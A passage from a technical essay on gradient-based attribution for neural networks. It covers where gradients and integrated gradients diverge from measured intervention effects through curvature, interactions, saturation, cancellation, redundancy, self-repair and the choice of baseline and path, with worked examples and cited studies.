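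| Output score M | Estimates for x₁ and x₂ | Separate effects | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | −3 and 2 | −3 and 2 | −1 | −1 |
| x₁x₂ | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 | −2 | −1 |
| x₁² + x₂² | −2 and −2 | −1 and −1 | −2 | −2 |
| x₁²x₂ | −2 and −1 | −1 and −1 | −2 | −1 |

For x₁x₂, the gradient correctly estimates that removing either feature alone lowers M by 1. These estimates add up to a fall of 2, but removing both features lowers M by only 1, because the product is already zero once one feature is zero. The difference comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which are 1 and make the second-order term +1 when both features change. The diagonal entries are zero, so each single estimate is exact.

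For the sum of squares, by contrast, the gradient gives the wrong effect for each feature, but the true individual effects add up to the effect of changing all the features together. Curvature and interaction are therefore separate sources of error, and correcting one does not correct the other.

Interactions can also make a sum too small. Let M = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if either feature is 1 and 0 if both are 0. When both features are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves M unchanged, and the gradient correctly gives zero for each. Setting both to 0 lowers M by 1, even though the separate effects sum to 0. Redundant attention heads can behave this way.

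So "x₁ is responsible for a drop of 1" and "x₂ is responsible for a drop of 1" can both be true of a total drop of 1. Woodward's account allows this, since each claim concerns a different intervention. But if someone adds up the scores of ten heads and concludes that together they account for 80% of an answer, they are making an untested claim about changing all ten at once. Zhang and Wang note that the cross terms between components don't affect a ranking by separate effects, but do affect the total for a group. With n components, the number of extra calculations needed to measure all the cross terms grows with n².

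Ancona and colleagues based a test called sensitivity-n on this. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the drop in the output when all n features are set to zero. Scoring each feature by removing it alone satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. In the product example, no pair of scores satisfies both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2, because the first requires scores of 1 and 1 and the second requires scores that add up to 1.

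They conclude that the methods they compare satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. In their proof, they wrongly claim that any non-linear model has two features whose separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. The sum of squares is a counterexample. Scores from removing one feature at a time satisfy sensitivity-n for every n on this function, although gradient × input doesn't. Interaction between features, not curvature alone, rules out a single set of additive removal scores.

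No method passes for every n on most networks, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each set size, they drew 100 random sets of features and correlated each set's summed scores with the drop in the output when that set was removed, averaging over a thousand inputs per dataset. Scores from removing one feature at a time did best for small sets and got worse as the sets grew. Integrated gradients, the path-averaging method, was better suited to large sets. On one handwritten digit, removing pixels in the order given by single removals reduced the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

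On a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect for almost every set size. That network behaved almost linearly, with each word adding its contribution regardless of context. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a pixel's effect wrong. These results may make the methods look more accurate than they are, because correlation ignores scale. Scores that were all twice too large would still correlate perfectly.

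### The best scores depend on the change

If one number per feature can't describe every intervention, a researcher could instead choose the interventions that matter and look for the numbers that describe those best. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure for this. Given a distribution of changes δ to the input and a list of scores φ, the infidelity is

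the average of (φ·δ − Δ)² over those changes.

Infidelity is zero if the scores predict every effect exactly. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best scores depend on the distribution of changes to the input. For vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, the best scores are the gradient. For removing one feature at a time, they are the measured effects of the removals divided by the features' values. For removing random sets of features with a particular weighting, they give the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it.

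The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows how the answer moves:

- If the only changes are single removals, the best scores are 1 and 1, and the infidelity is 0.
- If the only change is removing both, any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect. The Shapley value picks ½ and ½.
- If all three removals are equally likely, the best scores are ⅔ and ⅔, and the infidelity is 1/9. These scores are wrong about every one of the three removals, but no others do better on average.

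Yeh and colleagues also compared methods on ImageNet photographs by removing square patches. Gradient × input had an infidelity of 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.24, against 0.04 for scores optimised for square patches. The optimised scores were bound to do well, since they were fitted to the quantity being measured. The gap still indicates how far gradient-based scores fall short when the question is about patches.

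A small experiment with people suggests that this matters in practice. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on images with a photo of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the photo and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half the classifier was using. They were right 47% of the time with gradients and 53% with integrated gradients, both close to chance, and 88% with scores optimised for removing one half or the other. Those scores had an advantage because the researchers already knew the two possible answers and chose interventions that would distinguish them, but a researcher with a specific causal hypothesis can often do the same.

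*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reaches a similar result by treating an explanation as a simple model fitted to the network near one input. It shows that eight popular methods fit a linear model, but differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit. The plain gradient fits the network under very slight random noise. Gradient × input fits it as the whole input shrinks very slightly towards zero, which is very different from setting a feature to zero.

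They then prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. It compares an explanation with the linear model whose worst error over all inputs is smallest. However well the explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that model's. If the network is itself linear, the model's error is zero and one explanation can fit every neighbourhood. The proof finds an input that the explanation gets badly wrong and builds a neighbourhood around it. That neighbourhood may not matter to anyone, so the theorem alone is a weak reason to distrust a particular score.

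The experiment by Han and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and used each method to pick the features that mattered least. If a method picks well, changing those features should have little effect on the prediction. When they set the features to zero, the best methods were gradient × input, integrated gradients and three methods based on removing features. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and a version of it averaged over noisy inputs did best. If a benchmark tests explanations with only one kind of change, the choice of change largely determines which methods do best.

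This probably explains some of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method depends on assumptions, such as what to compare the input with, and that researchers should report them. Causal claims about networks can still be right or wrong. Once someone has stated the original input, the output score and the change, Δ has one correct value, and attribution scores can be judged by how close they are to it.

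### When the software returns the wrong derivative

So far, the derivative itself has been correct. At a kink, it may not be. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, give the example

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For positive x, the first term contributes x and the second contributes 0. For negative x, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes x. So f(x) = x, and its derivative is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, the widely used machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow return a derivative of 0. A ReLU has no derivative where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and both libraries use 0 there, so the backward pass combines two zeros.

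Using ½ instead would give the right answer for this function, but not for ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. There, the chain rule would give ½ × ½ + ½ = ¾ instead of 1. Kakade and Lee show that no single choice works for every way of writing the same function. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) also describes a program that always outputs zero but for which PyTorch sometimes returns a non-zero derivative.

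Such errors are rare for derivatives with respect to a network's weights, the case researchers have studied most closely. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, prove that if every unit has its own bias (a constant added to its input), the software computes the correct derivative wherever one exists. Without such biases, errors are possible but affect only a small fraction of the possible weights. In practice, units' inputs do sometimes fall exactly on the kink. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) compares two networks that started with the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order, one with 0 as the slope at the kink and the other with 1. The choice affected training, so some unit's input must have been exactly zero.

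Saliency maps show derivatives with respect to the input, which Lee and colleagues' guarantee does not cover. Exact zeros are also common in inputs. If an all-black image, stored as zeros, enters a ReLU layer without biases, every unit in that layer is at the ReLU's kink, and the software returns a gradient of zero for every pixel, regardless of how brightening the pixels would affect the network. A quick check is to change the feature slightly in each direction and rerun the network. For Kakade and Lee's function, moving x from 0 to 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, so the slope is 1.

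## What does a gradient near zero show?

A gradient of zero doesn't mean that the network ignores a feature or component. The output may have levelled off, two of the component's effects may cancel, or something else may take over if the component is removed. In the first two cases, the gradient can be zero even though actually changing the component would change the output. In the third, the gradient correctly indicates that changing this component alone does nothing, but the component may still be contributing to the output.

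### Saturation

The function M = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the change in x gives a predicted effect of 0 for setting x to 0, but M actually falls from 1 to 0. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use this example to show that gradients violate sensitivity, the rule that a feature should get a non-zero score if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output.

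Many functions flatten gradually. For example, M = 1 − e^(−5x) has a value of 0.993 and a slope of 0.034 at x = 1. The first-order estimate of the fall in M from setting x to 0 is therefore 0.034, but the actual fall is 0.993, about 29 times as large. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.12, because the second derivative at x = 1 is just −0.17. Nearly all the curvature is close to x = 0, where the second derivative reaches −25.

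Whether a gradient saturates can depend on where a researcher reads a component's value. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives −3 on the original input and 2 on the contrast input, and M rises by 1.5 per unit of the neuron's output. Patching the value either before or after the ReLU raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2 and M by 3. The gradient with respect to the value entering the ReLU is 0, so it gives an estimate of 0. The gradient with respect to the value leaving the ReLU is 1.5, which gives the correct estimate of 1.5 × 2 = 3. Kramár and colleagues use the value after the nonlinearity for this reason.

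The output score can saturate too. If M is the probability that a two-way classifier assigns to a label, and M is 0.999, its slope with respect to the logit is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Every feature's gradient is multiplied by that slope, so the features keep their ranking but all look unimportant.

### Saturated attention

Attention is an important source of saturation in language models. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing the current token's query vector with the earlier token's key vector. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight on the first is w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first token's score minus the second's, and the slope of w with respect to s is w(1 − w).

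| Lead s | Weight w | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Suppose patching a key moves the lead from 8 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003, which is about 260 times too small. The same problem occurs in longer prompts, because the slope of one token's weight with respect to another token's score is minus the product of the two weights, and all such products are close to 0 when one weight is close to 1.

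As an attention head concentrates its weight on one token, the gradients for its queries and keys shrink toward zero. The gradient for that token's value vector still passes through almost in full, because the head multiplies the value by a weight near 1. A gradient attribution may therefore detect the information a head copies but miss what made the head attend to that token.

Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model, on a prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing. Many of the components that the gradient wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose replacement substantially shifted an attention weight. Recomputing the softmax exactly removed many of these misses, which supports saturation as the explanation.

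Close agreement between gradients and ablations doesn't rule out saturation. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) removed filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) one at a time from Inception, an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a measure scored highest and compared those scores with the drop in the class score when each filter was removed. The gradient multiplied by the filter's activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop, against 0.79 for their own measure, which averages gradients along a path. They discount this result because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, but that is the right test for a claim about removing one filter. More seriously, they seem to have tested each measure on its own top ten filters. A saturated filter has a gradient near zero,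 so it would rarely be in the gradient's top ten, and the comparison would miss it.

### Cancellation

An attention head's output adds directly to the final logits, and it also changes what later layers compute. The gradient is the sum of the slopes along all these routes.

Suppose that patching a component raises M by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient is exact for the direct route but overstates the response of the later layers by 11%, the estimate is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, which is 99% too small.

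Kramár and colleagues saw signs of such cancellation among the neurons of Pythia-12B. In two of the three worst underestimates they highlight, the neurons' direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Later layers must therefore have cancelled at least 81% and 92% of those direct effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between indirect routes. The underestimates varied with the prompt pair, and averaging over many pairs made them less of a problem.

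If the routes cancel exactly, a gradient of zero is correct, since the component is a contributing cause but not a total one. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder. Likewise, one neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output itself.

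A different output score can reveal such a component. Mueller studied a learned feature in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, that promotes the next number in a sequence. An earlier analysis, which used the model's answer as M, had found nothing feeding into this feature. Using the feature's own activation as M, Mueller found earlier features that responded to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing lists.

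Cancellation may be more common in newer models than in GPT-2. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared these additions over about 100,000 tokens in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's addition pointed more strongly against it, so the next layer was responding to the first. In some of the directions that the first layer wrote to most strongly, the next layer removed about one unit for every unit added.

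GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Much of the evidence about gradients and patching comes from GPT-2 small, so it may understate the problem in other models. This is a guess, because Patrawala and colleagues did not test gradient attributions, and a layer that removes information from one direction may write it back in another, where the gradient would still reflect it.

### Redundancy

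The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals min(1, x). Replacing x with the sum of two features gives M = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the sum is 2 and M is 1.

| Change | Gradient times change | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both to 0 | 0 | −1 |

With one feature, setting it to 0 moves the input out of the flat region, so a single intervention is enough to detect the saturation. With two, removing either one only lowers the sum to 1, and M does not change. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of each single removal but not of removing both, and neither the gradient nor the single removals show that x₁ and x₂ contribute anything.

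This is the overdetermination that Méloux and colleagues warned about. In the standard philosophical example, which Mueller applies to networks, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break, which seems absurd.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an "actual cause" is meant to handle such cases. Roughly, a throw is an actual cause if the breakage depends on it once certain other variables are held fixed. Their early versions allow some of those variables to be held at values they did not actually have. If Billy had not thrown, the breakage would depend on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is his. Halpern's later revision permits only actual values. Because Billy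 did throw, Suzy's throw alone is no longer a cause, but the two throws together are, and each is part of that cause. Applied to min(1, x₁ + x₂), the early versions count x₁ as a cause and the revision counts it as part of one.

In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first and Billy's flies through empty air. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. So her throw is a cause and Billy's is not. We can apply the same test to a network by removing one head while freezing later heads at their original values, so that they can't take over.

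Mueller classes the backup heads in language models as preemption, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, each usually adds something measurable. Mueller also suggests that ablating components one at a time will find the main head and miss only its backup. This is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate, because otherwise ablating the main head would not change the output either.

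### How much later layers compensate

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small's circuit for the two-name task, where three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. On the prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the correct name's logit led by 2.57, and removing all three heads changed that lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads provided most of the compensation.

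McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and compared the resulting change in the answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to it. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Some later attention layers raised the answer's logit more than before, and some later MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between attention layers) lowered it less. The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

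Self-repair also occurs when a single head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated each head of Pythia-1B individually on a million tokens of ordinary training text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired the other 0.3. They found partial repair for many heads in the later layers, and similar results in other model families. The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

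Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before producing logits, the model rescales its running total to a standard size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

### Does self-repair make the gradient wrong?

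Self-repair doesn't necessarily make the gradient wrong. Suppose a head adds 1 to M and a later neuron subtracts 0.7, in proportion to the head's output. The slope with respect to the head's output is 0.3 per unit, and removing the head lowers M by 0.3, exactly as the gradient predicts. By Rushing and Nanda's measure, 0.7 has been repaired, because removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction. The gradient is wrong when the later response isn't proportional, for example when a backup does nothing until the main head's output falls below some threshold.

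Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested which kind of response occurs in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters moved these core neurons in steps from their original value (a dose of +1) to their value on the opposite statement (−1), and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict at each step. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 contributed more to the verdict as the core contributed less. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at the doses in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

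Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs because ablation releases an opposition that was already present, not because a backup switches on. The evidence comes mostly from one task and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. The response levelled off past a dose of −1, so a linear prediction would fail for stronger interventions.

Gradient times change on the original run can also miss a backup unit that responds linearly to the core. Suppose a unit contributes 2 − 2λ to the verdict, where λ is the dose. On the original run, λ is 1 and the unit contributes nothing, so its own gradient times change is 0. When the core is at the halfway point, λ is 0 and the unit contributes 2.

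Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt were removed from Pythia-410M one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the answer did so less, until almost no suppression remained.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from a useless component. The function M = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, from the discussion of interactions, shows why if we add a third feature x₃ that does not affect M. When all three features equal 1, x₂ and x₃ both have a gradient of 0, and removing either one alone leaves M unchanged. If x₁ is first set to 0, removing x₂ lowers M by 1, while removing x₃ still has no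 effect.

They then tried to find GPT-2 small's eight backup heads among the 141 heads outside the main three. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random backup head above a random non-backup head, so guessing scores 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.65. Actually ablating each head on its own scored 0.60, so replacing the gradient with an exact measurement did not help. Comparing each head's ablation effect before and after removing the three main heads scored 0.94, and so did the same comparison using gradient-based estimates. The test favours these before-and-after methods because researchers originally identified the backups by observing what happened after the main heads were removed, although that response is also what defines a backup.

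### What one can conclude, and how to find out more

A near-zero gradient shows that, at the given input, the chosen output score changes at a rate close to zero as the component changes. A known limit on how fast the gradient can change also limits the effect of a larger change to the component. Claims that the model doesn't use an attention head, or that removing the head would change nothing, need further evidence, starting with removing the head and measuring the effect.

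| Cause of the near-zero gradient | Effect of the change alone | Further intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Large | Change the value in steps: M barely moves at first, then moves quickly |
| Near-cancellation | Much larger than the estimate | Freeze later components at their original values: the effect grows |
| Redundancy | Near zero | Remove the other component first: the same change now has a large effect |
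| No influence | Near zero | The effect stays near zero in all these tests |

Freezing later components also reveals the effect of a main head whose backup comes later in the network. To distinguish this case from cancellation, a researcher can check what the later components do on the original run. Components that cancel the head's effect already push against the answer on that run, while a dormant backup contributes nothing.

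Redundancy is the hardest to find, because the researcher has to know which other component to remove. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and many more larger groups. The choice of heads matters. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output, their method scored only 0.40 at finding the backups, no better than guessing.

Mueller recommends testing components both by removing them from the original run and by restoring them after they have been removed. This catches some redundant components, such as the two heads earlier that could each produce "Mary", without a search for their partners. A gradient computed with the features removed can catch them too. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), it is 1 for each feature when both are 0. For x₁x₂, where both features are necessary, restoring one does nothing, but removing one from the original input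 lowers M by 1. Dormant backups can escape both tests because they contributed nothing on the original run, so removing or restoring their original value has no effect. Finding them requires disabling the main component first and then measuring everything else again.

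## Does averaging gradients along a path restore the match?

When one feature changes, the effect on the output is the size of the change times the average slope along the way. Gradient times change uses only the slope at the original input, so it fails if the output has levelled off there. One fix is to average the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced a method based on this, integrated gradients, which scores every feature at once. It is exact when only one feature changes. When several change, a feature's score can differ from the effect of changing that feature alone, and can have the wrong sign.

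### How integrated gradients works

The method needs a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, to stand for the absence of the features. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the original input (α = 1). With a black baseline, α = 0.5 is the photograph at half brightness. In practice, a researcher does the following:

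1. Make a series of evenly spaced inputs along the line.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on each one and save the gradient.
3. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by the feature's distance from its baseline value.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with M(x) − M(x′). If they differ much, repeat with more points.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

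Step 5 relies on completeness, the property that the exact scores always sum to the output at the original input minus the output at the baseline. This holds because each tiny step along the line changes M by the sum, over all features, of the feature's slope times its small movement. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in M, and grouping the same terms by feature gives the scores.

If only one feature differs from the baseline, averaging gradients along the path assigns it the whole change in output, so saturation is no longer a problem. The function M = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0 and points at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. They average ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is how far M falls when x goes to 0. Walker and colleagues give the score as 2, which leaves out the flat half of the path. For M = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1,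 gradient times change is only 0.034, while M falls by 0.993 when x goes to 0. Averaging over four points gives 0.93, and over ten points 0.98.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* shows the same problem in a real classifier. Inception labelled a photograph "fireboat" with probability 0.999961, but gradient × input, summed over all pixels, came to 0.000046. When the experimenters gradually brightened the photograph from black, the probability rose little after about a fifth of full brightness. The gradients were largest on the boat and its water spout in the dim images, but the area around the boat became relatively more important as the images got brighter.

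### When several features move together

When there are several features, they all move along the path at once, so the method measures the slope for x₁ at points where x₂ is also partway to its baseline. For M = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both features equal α along the path. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α, so its average is ½. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the derivative is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so its average is also ½.

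The table compares the scores with the effects of actually setting features to 0.

| Output score M | Input | Integrated gradients for x₁ and x₂ | Fall in M from setting only x₁, or only x₂, to 0 | Fall from setting both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 4x₁x₂ − 3x₁ | (1, 1) | −1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 1 |

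The scores sum to the joint effect in every row, as completeness requires. But the first two rows have the same scores, even though removing either feature destroys the output in one and has no effect in the other. A score of ½ therefore doesn't show whether a feature is necessary. It does show that redundant features are involved, which neither the gradient nor the single removals do.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the third function themselves. Since x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path, x₁ gets all the attribution, even though setting x₂ to 0 would also take M to 0. This doesn't violate the sensitivity rule, which only covers inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature.

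In the last row, x₁ gets a negative score although removing it lowers M. The derivative of M with respect to x₁ is 4x₂ − 3, which rises from −3 at the baseline to 1 at the original input and averages −1 along the path. But removing x₁ alone leaves x₂ at its original value, so the effect depends only on the derivative there, which is 1.

Integrated gradients corrects for curvature, but not for interactions between features. If the features don't interact, so that M = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the slope for x₁ doesn't depend on x₂, and the score for x₁ is f₁(x₁) − f₁(x′₁). This is exactly how much M falls when x₁ alone is set to its baseline value, however curved f₁ is.

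### What the scores measure

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) says that integrated gradients shows which pixels, when scaled along the path, most increased the output. Each step along the path is a small intervention on all the features. A feature's score adds up its contributions to the effects of those steps, with the other features at the values they have at each step. Only the sum of all the features' scores matches the effect of replacing the whole input with the baseline in one intervention.

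This way of dividing up the total is an accounting rule that economists call Aumann–Shapley and use to split the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, the rule attributed 46% of the prediction score to bonded pairs of atoms and −3% to all other pairs. The 46% comes from a path on which every other feature was fading too, so it doesn't establish that deleting the bonds would roughly halve the score.

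### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. The baseline must contain no signal because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its output for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect what is in it. For text, they set the word vectors to zero, although no real text has such vectors. The baseline also has to be far enough from the input for the path to leave the flat region.

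Whatever the baseline, the method gives a score of 0 to any feature that already has its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. With a baseline of 0, a patient whose blood sugar is 0 would get a score of 0 for blood sugar, although that level would be fatal. The score is technically correct, since changing the value to 0 changes nothing, but a doctor would want a comparison with a healthy level.

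The article considers several other baselines for images. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids the blindness, but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, so researchers average the scores over many noisy images or over real examples. They then have to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline.

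Averaging over baselines doesn't always help. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines on the line between the original baseline and the input, and proves that this gives more weight to gradients near the input. This makes the result worse if the output is saturated near the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, spreading the baselines evenly between 0 and 2 gives a score of 0.25, compared with 1 for a baseline of 0.

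For a specific causal question, the best baseline is usually an input that differs from the original only in the property being studied, like the contrast input in activation patching. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies this to medical images by generating a version of the patient's scan without the disease. If that version were perfect, healthy regions would score zero because they wouldn't change. The paper also proves that the upper limit on the error falls as the generated scan gets closer to the perfect one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues more generally that an explicit baseline makes clear which question is being asked, though the path from it may still pass through unrealistic inputs.

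The choice of baseline makes a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested attributions on 500 ImageNet photographs by adding and deleting pixels in order of attribution score. On its combined measure, where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zeros baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

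These figures don't show that a blurred baseline is closer to the truth, because the tests also have to replace the deleted pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of replacement affects which methods score best, even for a linear model. Integrated gradients and gradient × input are among the methods with the best possible deletion score if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but different methods are best if it replaces them with random noise.

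### The choice of path

Every smooth path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, but different paths divide the total differently. Suppose the function is x₁x₂ and the path moves x₁ from 0 to 1, then does the same for x₂. Moving x₁ doesn't change the output while x₂ is 0, so x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets 1. If x₂ moves first, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

The feature that moves last gets exactly its single-feature effect, because all the others have already reached their original values. Only one feature can be last, so a single path cannot generally give every feature its single-feature effect. Averaging over every possible order gives the Shapley value. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Shapley value is ½ for each feature, while integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

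They defend the straight line by appealing to symmetry. If two features play the same role in the function and have the same values, they should get the same score, and the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. They also argue that path methods are the only ones with a short list of desirable properties. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found problems with the uniqueness claims and fixed them by adding a condition, roughly that no feature gets a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. These arguments are about how to divide credit fairly, and they don't show that a feature's share equals the effect of changing it.

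The straight path gives the smaller feature in max(x₁, x₂) a score of zero, which is correct for the intervention of lowering that feature, because the maximum doesn't change. *IG2* (2024) objects to the straight path because of this zero, and gets a non-zero score by using a different baseline and path. Its score therefore measures something other than the effect of lowering that feature.

### Flat stretches can dominate the average

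The flat part of the path, where the output barely changes, can contribute more to the scores than the part where the output rises. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total rise, and computed the scores from each part separately. For Inception-v3, this point came on average 28% of the way along, and the scores from the flat part were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the rising part. The ratio was about 1.8 for two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

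Completeness still holds because the positive and negative scores from the flat part largely cancel. If x₁ pushes M up by 5 over the flat part while x₂ pushes it down by 5, M stays level but both features get large scores. For Inception-v3, the final map was more similar to the map from the flat part (a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) than to the map from the rising part (0.63).

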